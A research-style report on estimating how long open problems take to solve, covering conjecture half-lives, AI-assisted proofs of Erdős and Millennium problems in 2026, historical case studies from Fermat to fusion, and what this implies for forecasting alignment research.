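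The rate of new conjectures on Hisano and Sornette's list about tripled every 55 years, roughly in step with world population. At that pace, two thirds of all conjectures ever stated are less than 55 years old, and none of those can have taken a century to prove. This biases a sample of solved problems toward quick proofs. Under their formula, if conjectures take 100 years to prove on average, those already proved will have taken an average of only about 33 (own arithmetic), because most of the slow ones are too recent to have been proved yet.

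Relying on famous conjectures biases the estimate the other way, toward longer waits, because a conjecture settled within months may never get an encyclopedia entry. Hisano and Sornette found signs of such gaps in their list, whose open conjectures were older than expected given how fast the list was growing. They concluded that many conjectures with shorter waits were missing, and repeated the analysis without any waits under 20 years. This exclusion doesn't bias the estimate if the chance of a solution is the same every year, since the time already waited then makes no difference. But if some conjectures are easier than others, it removes mostly the easy ones, and the estimate mainly reflects the harder ones.

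A less selective list suggests how large this effect is. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, some deep and many obscure, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, mostly before AI could contribute much. Assuming that about 650 were open during that period, as there were when the article came out, the rate is about 10 per cent a year (own arithmetic), ten times Hisano and Sornette's. The true rate was lower, because some of the 111 were marked solved when somebody rediscovered an old proof, but the estimate clearly depends a great deal on the choice of list.

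Bergal names further biases. People may remember an old conjecture better if someone solved it, and they remember recent solutions more easily. There is also little data on the longest waits.

The growing number of mathematicians is harder to account for. If the chance of a proof rose in proportion to world population, at about 1.8 per cent a year, a 1 per cent chance in 1950 would have become nearly 4 per cent by 2026 (own arithmetic). But the number of conjectures grew about as fast as the population, so the attention each one receives may hardly have changed (own inference).

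Hisano and Sornette themselves thought that mathematics had changed too much over the period, and that the data were too few, to draw a meaningful conclusion. About half a dozen solved conjectures didn't fit even their best model. They offered the 41 per cent only as a best guess for anyone who insisted on one.

### Whether waiting times reveal the number of insights

The shape of these curves might show how many insights a proof required. If a proof takes several equal steps in sequence, the waiting times follow the Erlang distribution, which has a hump. With four steps averaging 25 years each, hardly any conjectures are proved in the first 20 years, and the most common wait is about 75 years. With a single step averaging 100 years, the curve is highest at the start and only goes down. The published fits have no hump, which seems to favour a single step.

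The data can't support this, though. Hisano and Sornette also tried two humped curves, the lognormal and the inverse Gaussian, and couldn't tell them apart from the exponential. The average wait is 137 years under the lognormal, 72 under the inverse Gaussian and 100 under the exponential. Counting from 1971, all three give P versus NP a 41 or 42 per cent chance of being solved by 2024. Given that the problem was still open in 2012, its chance of being solved by 2024 is 21 per cent under the inverse Gaussian, nearly twice the chance under the exponential, because the inverse Gaussian's yearly chance is still higher at this age than it was early on (own arithmetic).

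More data of the same kind wouldn't settle it either, because differences between problems can hide the hump completely. Imagine that every conjecture takes exactly two insights, one after the other. For some conjectures each insight takes a few months on average, for others nearly a century, and every average between 0 and 100 years is equally common. Measure time in centuries and call the average for one conjecture *u*. The chance that this conjecture is still open after time *t* is (1 + *t*/*u*)e<sup>−*t*/*u*</sup>. To get the share of all conjectures still open, take the average over every *u* from 0 to 1:

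share still open = ∫(1 + *t*/*u*)e<sup>−*t*/*u*</sup>d*u* = e<sup>−*t*</sup>

The expression inside the integral is the derivative of *u*e<sup>−*t*/*u*</sup>, so it integrates directly to exactly the curve for a single insight with an average wait of 100 years (own arithmetic). Even with a perfect list of a million conjectures and their dates, a historian could not tell whether every proof takes one insight or, as here, two. The same method works for three or more insights, with a different spread of averages.

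The half-life of conjectures can serve as a crude forecast of how long a whole problem will take to solve, but it shouldn't be multiplied by the number of missing insights. The time each conjecture stayed open already includes the time it took to find all the insights its proof needed.

### P versus NP after the deadline

No solution had appeared by the end of 2024. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described the question as still open at the end of November 2026. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for an answer, still lists it as unsolved.

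This outcome is very weak evidence about the forecasts. Someone who in 2012 thought half-lives of 53 and 117 years equally likely should have raised the probability of the longer one only from 50 to 52 per cent by 2024 (own arithmetic). A solution in 2023 would have favoured the shorter half-life by about two to one, which is somewhat stronger evidence but still from only one case.

Mathematicians have proved that certain ideas aren't enough to settle P versus NP, which they haven't done for most other open problems. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes three barriers that each rule out a family of proof techniques. The oldest, from 1975, applies to proofs that would still work word for word if every computer had a device that instantly answered one fixed type of question. Many proofs about computation are of this kind. But Theodore Baker, John Gill and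 Robert Solovay described one such device that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different, so no proof of this kind can settle the question.

Barriers like these are the best possible evidence that a problem is missing a conceptual insight, and alignment has no evidence as strong. But nobody can tell from them how many insights are missing (own inference).

Expert opinion has changed much faster than the historical data. In June 2026, a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) stated that there wasn't even a viable approach to P versus NP, and that readers would also fail at much simpler questions. In November, Basu and Sabin reported that Scott Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ was "not far". In between, AI systems solved several problems he had expected to be out of reach.

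### How AI changed the rate

The first reports of AI solving open problems were mistaken. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions in existing papers. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made a similar mistake at Christmas with a problem that Erdős had settled in 1977. On 4 January 2026 they used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve another problem, about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

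AI companies then ran their systems on long lists of problems. Quanta Magazine reports the results for two Google DeepMind teams, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports OpenAI's.

| Date | Company | Problems tried | New solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Google DeepMind | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | about 4,000 | 372 groups of results | about 9% |

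The rows aren't strictly comparable. The DeepMind teams used Erdős problems, and the second team used only those already written in formal logic. OpenAI drew on most areas of mathematics, and some of its 372 results are partial progress. But the trend is hard to dismiss, since OpenAI's problems were probably no easier on the whole.

At Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1 per cent a year, mathematicians would need almost ten years to settle 9 per cent of a list (own arithmetic). Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the average result took OpenAI's model the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. More time with the same model wouldn't necessarily settle another 9 per cent, because it has already solved the problems that were easy for it, and the remaining 3,600 or so may have to wait for a better model. The time that conjectures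 stay open may then be better measured in model generations than in years (own inference).

The Millennium Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, show the change most clearly. Mathematicians settled one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, in the first 26 years. A constant rate of 1 per cent a year predicts 1.6, which is close to the actual count. Then OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing fluids, on 8 September 2026, and an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. At the old rate, the chance of two or more of the remaining six being solved within those ten weeks is less than 1 in 10,000 (own arithmetic). Choosing the ten weeks afterwards exaggerates the surprise, but far too little to make a constant rate plausible.

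Experts also expected progress to be slower than it was. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at dinner on 19 November whether AI would still need several years to prove the hypothesis. He warned against being sure of such things, and woke up the next morning to the announcement.

### What people have checked

OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts. The next day, the company withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Those 17 are about 2 per cent of the total (own calculation). This is a minimum, because it covers only errors found in the first days. One of the affected manuscripts contained a result about the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Problem.

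Some of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Aaronson wrote on 7 October that hardly any human had understood any of the manuscripts yet. Three weeks later, specialists had closely studied at least one, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. In a November post about later results, Computational Complexity explicitly assumed that the proofs were correct and discussed what would follow. According to Engadget, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wanted people to treat the claim that one OpenAI agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others could repeat it.

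The Riemann hypothesis has had the most thorough check. It says that certain values at which a particular function equals zero all lie on one line, and it would explain a great deal about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge published his proof, which he found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code. Volunteers certified it within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they confirmed:

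1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several programs checked the proof, and for two of these there is a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false one.

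IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication and won general acceptance, and at least two years have passed.

### New ideas or new combinations

An insight count depends on whether these proofs contain new ideas or combine known ones. The table covers six of the most important proofs, and its descriptions of each proof's main idea are provisional.

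| Problem | Years open | Main idea, as far as anyone can tell | Checking so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem | 80 | Known tools from a distant field | Nine leading mathematicians |
| Navier–Stokes | about 90 | Unclear, but people were already close | Formal check by OpenAI; mathematicians believe it |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 24 | A new kind of code | Formal proof, and study by specialists |
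| Riemann hypothesis | 167 | Apparently a combination of known methods | Formal proof, certified independently |
| VP versus VNP | 47 | Possibly a new framework | Formal proofs, one with outside machine checks |
| Speed of matrix multiplication | 57 | Possibly the same framework | Formal proof by OpenAI |

Erdős's unit distance problem asks how many pairs of n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed his 1946 conjecture about the answer. In May 2026 OpenAI's model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The tools already existed, so a strict count of new concepts would be zero. Fields medalist Timothy Gowers would still have recommended the paper to one of the best journals without hesitation. Within weeks, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős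 conjecture.

A still simpler case concerns Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to a pattern in number theory that mathematicians had tried to rule out for decades. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an eight-page proof by OpenAI. Mathematicians shortened it to six pages, using a classic result by David Masser among other things, and then to five. If the report is accurate, the missing piece was small and specialists could have understood it at once, but for decades nobody had thought of trying it. That would make it a strong example of a missing insight, except that a machine could reach it by running through known ideas.

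The Unique Games proof looks more like a new concept. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009, at first found the proof nearly unreadable and compared its central construction to something alien. After weeks of study, she could describe the innovation as a new code, a way of writing information so that a few quick tests reveal tampering. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reproduces the summary of her talk, titled "The Unique Games Conjecture – Proved (!!?)". Moshkovitz also identified two smaller ingredients that she thought were useful in their own right, so even a leading expert's account could be counted as one insight or three.

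Navier–Stokes was probably the least surprising of the six. Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, said everyone had expected it to be the next Millennium Problem to be solved. But NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians learned very little from the 166-page solution. James Maynard, at Oxford, found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

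The gap between proof and understanding is wider still for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge steered the research and tried several approaches from early October. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) says that the breakthrough on 15 November came from combining existing methods. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes one idea that Alpöge credits to Claude, a choice of how long to make a certain chain of constructions. That sounds like a technical adjustment, but it could be the step that made everything else work. Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered all the mathematics in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will help explain its new ideas.

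So a problem can have a certified solution even if nobody can count the insights in it. Ngo's criterion, that people with a breakthrough should be able to explain the main idea, relies on the assumption that whoever finds a solution also understands it. The 2026 proofs show that this isn't always true (own inference).

The last two problems in the table are closest to P versus NP. VP versus VNP concerns two formulas that combine the numbers in an *n*-by-*n* grid and differ only in some minus signs. Computers can quickly evaluate the one with minus signs, the determinant. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to evaluate the other, the permanent, grows faster than any polynomial, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>100</sup>. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had long considered this a warm-up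 for P versus NP. Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of Valiant's conjecture on 23 November.

The next day OpenAI claimed to know exactly how fast computers can multiply matrices. The school method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, so doubling *n* means eight times the work. OpenAI had already described a method with an exponent of 9/4, which reduces that to about 4.8 times (own arithmetic). Now it claimed that no method could have a lower exponent. Describing a fast method is enough to show that one exists, but a proof that none exists must rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. A proof that P and NP differ would have to do the same. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he never expected this to be much easier than P versus NP.

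According to the Czech report *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz, 2026), several of the recent results come from a shared mathematical framework based on the geometry of tensors (grids of numbers with any number of dimensions). If so, one idea may have settled several famous problems within days of each other, and counting solved problems would overstate the number of insights.

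The six problems had been open for between 24 and 167 years, with a median of about 69, the same as Hisano and Sornette's half-life. The match is a coincidence, since the median depends on which six problems are chosen. But it reveals a weakness in all three studies, because a researcher who added these waiting times to the old lists would see nothing unusual. AI solves problems of every age, so only the dates of the solutions, all within about six months, show that something has changed (own inference).

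### A statement to prove and a proof to check

A funder might take these results as good news for alignment. If AI can so quickly increase the rate at which conjectures are resolved, it could perhaps also speed up the discovery of missing insights about AI systems. The main obstacle is that most alignment problems have no agreed statement to compare a proof with, so they would fail the first of the four checks on the Riemann proof.

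When Aaronson began teaching a university course on alignment theory in 2026, he found no textbook and no core of substantial theorems that the field accepts as its foundation, so he runs the course as a discussion seminar. He can explain to students what it would mean to settle P versus NP, which is still an open problem, but he can't explain what it would mean to solve alignment.

Agreeing on the exact statement of a problem takes work even in mathematics. Erdős sometimes worded his problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to decide which version was most sensible. Once he had, a stranger could send in a solution and others could check it. Barreto and Price relied on that checking, since Price says he can't judge the proofs himself.

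Reliable checking also let people discard the failed attempts by OpenAI's model, so its failure on roughly 3,600 of the 4,000 problems did no harm. If reviewers instead had 4,000 proposals for solving parts of alignment, of which 372 were right, and accepted every correct proposal but also one in five of the wrong ones, they would accept about 1,100. Two thirds of those would be wrong (own arithmetic). A better model would produce more good proposals, but also more convincing bad ones.

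Parts of alignment theory meet the standard of mathematics. A computer could check the proof behind logical induction, the 2016 result on assigning probabilities to unproved statements, but it couldn't check whether a system that reasons this way is any safer.

The half-lives leave out the time spent finding the right question, because all three studies measure a conjecture's age from the day someone states it precisely. For logical induction, settling on the right requirement took decades. In most of alignment, people are still looking for the right questions (own inference).

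## Solved problems whose insights can be counted afterwards

Once a problem is solved, historians can count the insights it took and ask whether anyone could have known the number beforehand. Fermat's Last Theorem, the Poincaré conjecture, general relativity and powered flight are good test cases because their histories are well documented. The counts below include an idea if the final solution relied on it and the solvers or historians single it out. As with computer chess, someone else could reasonably count the ideas differently.

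### Fermat's Last Theorem

In 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed in the margin of a book that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. In the 19th century Ernst Kummer found that many attempted proofs had failed because they used number systems in which some numbers break down into primes in more than one way. He got around this problem for every prime exponent up to 100 except 37, 59 and 67. Andrew Wiles, who proved the theorem, said in *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles* (Raussen, 2016) that after Kummer, people spent a century refining old methods without a fundamentally new idea.

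The successful ideas came from the study of elliptic curves, which are equations such as *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*(*x* + 9)(*x* − 16). If we keep only the remainders after dividing by a prime, say 11, this equation has 15 solutions, and mathematicians add one more "at infinity" to make 16. Subtracting 16 from 11 + 1 gives −4 (own arithmetic). A modular form is a highly symmetric function that mathematicians can write as an infinite sum, and one of these forms has −4 as its 11th coefficient. Its other coefficients match the same calculation for nearly all other primes, so mathematicians call the curve "modular".

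Rubin and Silverberg's *A Report on Wiles' Cambridge Lectures* traces the next steps. In 1955 Yutaka Taniyama posed problems that amounted to a weak form of the modularity conjecture, which says that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. Goro Shimura gave the conjecture its present form in the early 1960s. In 1985 Gerhard Frey noticed that a solution to Fermat's equation, *a*<sup>*p*</sup> + *b*<sup>*p*</sup> = *c*<sup>*p*</sup>, would produce a very strange elliptic curve, *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*(*x* − *a*<sup>*p*</sup>)(*x* + *b*<sup>*p*</sup>). He argued that this curve couldn't be modular, and Kenneth Ribet proved it a year later. If the modularity conjecture was true, Frey's curve could not exist, so Fermat's equation had no solution.

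Wiles heard about Ribet's result in 1986 and spent seven years proving enough of the conjecture to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. *On the Depth of Wiles's Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Cheng and McLarty, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of originality in his work, inventing new ideas and combining old ones. His new ideas included restating the problem as a comparison between two algebraic structures and, with Richard Taylor, adding extra primes to make the comparison easier. He also combined two existing methods that had each failed on their own. Someone could count this as one insight or at least three.

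The number of insights that seemed to be missing changed quickly near the end. In 1984, ten years before the solution, a mathematician could have named the modularity conjecture as an important open problem but had no reason to connect it with Fermat's Last Theorem. Yves Hellegouarch had linked Fermat's equation to elliptic curves from the late 1960s, but he used the link to learn about the curves. By the end of 1986, only one step seemed to be missing, which was to prove enough of the modularity conjecture to imply Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles says in NOVA's *Solving Fermat* that nobody had any idea how to approach it.

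Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, but referees found a gap. That December he said he expected to close it soon using the ideas he had already presented, so at that point he would have counted zero missing insights. He needed another idea, which he found in September 1994 while working with Taylor.

The list of missing steps also depends on the route taken to a proof. *Galois representations and modular forms* describes how Frey's work led some mathematicians to try linking Fermat's Last Theorem to other open conjectures instead. *Understanding Fermat's Last Theorem's Proofs* (2025) outlines a later proof that keeps Frey's curve but replaces both Ribet's theorem and the modularity conjecture with a single, stronger conjecture by Jean-Pierre Serre, which mathematicians proved in 2008.

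### The Poincaré conjecture

In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether a closed three-dimensional space must be a sphere, meaning the three-dimensional counterpart of a ball's surface, if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Yau's *Structure of Three-Manifolds* describes decades of attempts to simplify such spaces by cutting and gluing them. One of the main tools, Dehn's lemma, took almost fifty years to prove correctly. In the late 1970s William Thurston conjectured that all closed three-dimensional spaces are made of pieces of a few standard kinds, which would settle Poincaré's question as a special case. He proved this for many spaces, but his method was difficult to apply to the ones Poincaré asked about.

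Richard Hamilton tried changing the shape of a space gradually until it was easy to recognise. His 1979 equation, the Ricci flow, is:

∂*g*<sub>*ij*</sub>/∂*t* = −2*R*<sub>*ij*</sub>

Here *g* gives the distances in the space and *R* measures its curvature. The equation smooths out irregularities much as heat spreads through metal. By my own arithmetic, a round three-dimensional sphere of radius 1 stays round as it shrinks to a point at time 1/4. In 1982 Hamilton proved that any space with positive Ricci curvature becomes round under the flow if it is rescaled to keep its volume constant. Other spaces can develop thin necks that pinch off, so he proposed cutting out the necks, capping the ends and restarting the flow.

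For this to work, someone had to show that any finite stretch of time would need only finitely many cuts. *Hamilton-Perelman's Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture and the Geometrization Conjecture* names this as one of two main obstacles. The other was ruling out a kind of collapse that Hamilton had already conjectured couldn't happen. In 2002 and 2003, Grigori Perelman overcame both obstacles using a new quantity, similar to entropy in physics, that never decreases during the flow.

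Tao writes in *Perelman's Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture* that the flow with surgery makes any space of the kind Poincaré described disappear in finite time, and that surgery on such a space leaves only separate spheres. Reversing the cuts joins these spheres into a single sphere, so the original space must have been a sphere.

The Poincaré conjecture is probably the best case for counting missing insights. By the late 1990s an expert could have correctly named the two missing results. But Hamilton's programme was already well advanced by then, and the expert wouldn't have known how to prove either result. Perelman wrote only that he was carrying out "some details" of the programme, but Kominers (2008), in *Perelman, Poincaré, and the Ricci Flow*, calls the arguments highly innovative and says mathematicians spent years checking them and filling in the steps.

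### General relativity

Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity implied that no influence can travel faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly. Einstein began working on this conflict in 1907, when he realised that people in free fall don't feel their own weight. He concluded that, in a small region, gravity has the same effects as acceleration. In 1912 he decided that gravity was a curvature of space and time. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, pointed him to the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had begun to develop in 1854. In November 1915 Einstein found equations that were valid in all coordinate systems.

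It is unclear whether this last step was a new insight. The historian John Norton and others found from Einstein's notebook that he had considered almost the right equations in the winter of 1912–13. He rejected them because he wrongly thought they didn't agree with Newton's law when gravity is weak. Mercury's orbit had an unexplained shift of about 43 seconds of arc per century. The equations he published in 1913 accounted for only 18 of those seconds, and the 1915 equations accounted for all of them. A colleague with a list of missing ideas might have crossed off the field equations in 1913 and put them back two years later (own illustration).

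The problem that general relativity solved in 1915 was visible ten years earlier. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Newton's theory didn't fully explain Mercury's orbit, and Poincaré suggested in 1905 that gravity should travel at the speed of light. If the problem began with Mercury, it took 56 years to solve, instead of the eight years counted from 1907. But in 1905 nobody could have listed the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, or curved spacetime, as a missing idea.

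### Powered flight

In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley designed an aircraft with fixed wings for lift and separate paddles to push it forward. Earlier designers usually tried to get both from flapping wings. Otto Lilienthal published careful measurements of curved wings in 1889 and made about 2,000 glides before a fatal crash in 1896. In 1899 Wilbur Wright thought of twisting the two wings in opposite directions to control an aircraft's roll. He and his brother Orville later realised they could design a propeller as a rotating wing, and they flew a powered aircraft in December 1903.

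Two experts on flight published lists of what was missing. In *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894), Octave Chanute, an American engineer, divided the problem into ten parts, including the motor, the propeller, the wings, balance, steering, take-off and landing. In a 1901 lecture, Wilbur Wright reduced it to three: wings, power, and balance and steering. He considered the first two already partly solved.

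Wright correctly saw that control was important, but the other two problems still took a lot of work. His gliders had produced less lift than published figures predicted, so that autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes. They then found that no usable theory of propellers existed. Chanute's list of ten was a better guide to the work ahead, although most of its items needed no new concept.

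### Whether more insights meant a longer wait

The table uses one reasonable selection of insights for each problem, made for this report. The last column covers those still missing ten years before the solution.

| Problem | Posed and solved | Insights | Gaps | Could someone have listed the missing ones ten years earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1637–1994 (357 years) | Modularity conjecture (1955), Frey's curve (1985), Ribet's proof (1986), Wiles and Taylor's methods (1994) | 30, 1 and 8 years | None of three |
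| Poincaré conjecture | 1904–2003 (99 years) | Ricci flow (1979), surgery (1995), Perelman's control of the flow (2002) | 16 and 7 years | Both, as problems |
| General relativity | 1907–1915 (8 years) | Gravity and acceleration (1907), curved spacetime (1912), final equations (1915) | 5 and 3 years | None of three |
| Powered flight | 1799–1903 (104 years) | Separate lift and thrust (1799), curved wings (1889), control by twisting (1899), propeller as a wing (1903) | 90, 10 and 4 years | Both, as problems |

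The two problems with four insights took longer to solve than the two with three, but this pattern depends on how the insights are counted. If Frey's and Ribet's contributions were combined, Fermat would have three insights, and if Thurston's conjecture were included, Poincaré would have four. Fermat would then have fewer insights than Poincaré, even though it took more than three times as long to solve.

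Even a correct count of the insights would have been nearly useless for predicting when a problem would be solved. By this report's own arithmetic, the average time per insight ranges from under three years for general relativity to 89 years for Fermat's Last Theorem. Cheng and McLarty warn against treating a long wait as proof that the solution is difficult. A problem may stay open for centuries because nobody has had the right idea, and mathematicians can find a very technical proof quickly if the necessary tools exist.

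Much of the time also passed before the first insight in the table, 318 of the 357 years for Fermat and 75 of the 99 for Poincaré. In all four cases the last gap was shorter than the first. If the order of the gaps were random, this would happen one time in 16 (own arithmetic), which is weak evidence that insights come faster near the end. One plausible reason is that a promising approach attracts people. As a professional, Wiles had put Fermat aside because he could have spent years getting nowhere, and he returned to it only after Ribet's result.

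Ten insights in total were still missing ten years before these solutions. A well-informed contemporary could have listed four of them as problems to solve, all from Hamilton's programme or Chanute's list. A count may therefore be fairly reliable once a field has a workable plan, but without one, researchers may not even know which subject the missing ideas belong to (own inference).

### Spaceflight and fusion

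Drexler's example of spaceflight is useful here because engineers had the central theory so early. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the rocket equation:

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Reaching orbit takes a change in speed of about 9.4 kilometres per second, allowing for gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second, a single-stage rocket must start out about 23 times as heavy as it ends up, so propellant makes up 96 per cent of its starting mass. With two equal stages, the rocket's mass needs to fall by a factor of only 4.8 during each burn (own arithmetic), because the rocket can drop its first engine and empty tanks along the way.

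The American engineer Robert Goddard patented a multi-stage rocket in 1914. Someone could reasonably have said then that spaceflight was missing no central insight, yet Sputnik didn't reach orbit until 1957, 43 years later. Engineers still had to build reliable pumps, cool the engines and guide the rocket, and governments had to pay for it. This work required many smaller ideas, which would count as insights under a broader definition.

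Controlled nuclear fusion has taken even longer. Physicists fused heavy hydrogen in a laboratory in 1934. By the mid-1950s, Soviet physicists had proposed the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic container for hot fuel, and the British engineer John Lawson had worked out how hot and dense the fuel must be, and how long it must keep its heat. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California hit a target with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, and the target released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. But the lasers used about 300 megajoules of electricity, so the fusion energy was about 1 per cent of that (own arithmetic). No fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid yet.

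In 1982 a German fusion team unexpectedly found conditions in which a tokamak's fuel held its heat about twice as long as usual. So the number of insights missing in the 1950s was probably not exactly zero, but most of the effort since then has gone into improving machines based on known principles. A funder who counted only missing insights would have expected fusion power decades ago.

### When several people find the same thing

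Simultaneous discoveries may help show whether insights depend on rare individuals or follow from accumulated work. Several people should find an insight independently at about the same time if earlier work has made it almost inevitable, but this should seldom happen if the insight needs an exceptional mind.

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 multiple discoveries he had studied with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two discoverers (people or groups), 51 had three, and the rest had four or more. Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. Many discoveries only look unique because rivals give up when they see someone else's publication.

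The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton replied that chance can explain such figures. Suppose many people independently look for each possible discovery, and on average one of them succeeds. By the Poisson distribution, which describes how often unlikely events occur when there are many chances, 37 per cent of the possible discoveries will have no discoverer, 37 per cent will have one, and 26 per cent will have two or more. Multiples will then be 42 per cent of the discoveries actually made (own arithmetic), even though over a third of possible discoveries go unmade. So even a great many multiples wouldn't show that discoveries are inevitable.

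Simonton found that Poisson distributions with an average near one fit lists of multiple discoveries fairly well, but they don't explain the extreme cases. Merton's list includes 11 discoveries that were each made independently by six or more people or groups, while the best-fitting Poisson distribution predicts about two (this report's calculation). Some ideas were probably much easier to find than others once the background work existed.

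All of this depends on what counts as the same discovery. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, found that the dozen or so people whom historians often credit with discovering energy conservation between 1830 and 1850 hadn't all said the same thing. One wrote about engines, for example, and another about the heat of the human body. If the insight is "energy is conserved", about a dozen people found it, but a more exact description would split it into several discoveries.

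There is a similar dispute over general relativity. The mathematician David Hilbert presented equations closely related to Einstein's on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein presented his final version. In 1997 three historians reported that printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper differed from the published version, and concluded that he hadn't found the final equations first. Others disagree, partly because a piece of the proofs is missing.

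Mathematical conjectures mostly avoid the problem, because everyone is trying to prove the same statement. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists about 60 conjectures proved since 1960, with independent provers for only four (own count). That is much less than Simonton's model would suggest, though the list probably misses people who came second or stopped when they heard of a proof. People can also arrive at part of the same insight without proving anything. Hellegouarch and V. Demyanenko had both connected Fermat's equation with elliptic curves by 1971, well before Frey.

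The dispute matters to someone deciding how many researchers to fund. On Merton's view, an insight will arrive soon after the necessary groundwork is done, so funding the groundwork is the best way to speed it up. On Simonton's view, extra attempts help directly, and doubling their number would reduce the share of discoveries nobody makes from 37 to 14 per cent (own arithmetic).

### Steady growth and breakthroughs

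Kang and colleagues studied accumulation on a much larger scale, using 213 million publications and 7.6 million patents. They treated each paper as a belief and each citation as a sign that one belief builds on another. Their index of knowledge measures how much the pattern of citations reduces uncertainty in the network. Publications grew exponentially, but the index grew almost linearly, in patents as well as science.

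If the index is a good measure of knowledge, its steady growth agrees with the steady pace of discovery that Rescher observed. But the index is the difference between two entropies, which are logarithms. The logarithm of a quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows linearly, so some of the steady growth may come from the formula (own inference). Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the index is new and not yet widely accepted, and that it does not use the papers' content.

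They also found turning points where the rate of growth changed, in fields as a whole and in narrower subjects. These were more common when a field had produced a highly disruptive paper, meaning one that later authors cite without citing the work it was based on. The score for a paper is:

disruption = (papers citing only it − papers citing both it and its sources) / all papers citing either

In an invented example where 70 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and its sources, and 20 cite only its sources, the score is 0.6. The number of publications did not change noticeably around the turning points. This fits the view that a breakthrough can change a field's direction without a sudden increase in effort, although a correlation can't show that the disruptive papers caused the change.

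The index is also very unevenly spread across publications. About 9 per cent of them account for 91 per cent of it, so an average publication in the top group contributes about 100 times as much as one in the rest (own arithmetic). This concentration fits the view that progress comes from breakthroughs. It is also compatible with the steady accumulation shown by the straight line, because a whole field can grow steadily even when a few papers make very large contributions.

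Wiles told NOVA that his work was like exploring a dark mansion, where he spent about six months stumbling around each room before he found the light switch. He said a breakthrough might take a moment or a day or two, but couldn't have happened without the months before it. In May 1993 he was casually reading a research paper when a mention of a 19th-century construction gave him what he thought was the last step. An insight count would include that moment but not the seven years of work that allowed him to recognise the construction's importance.

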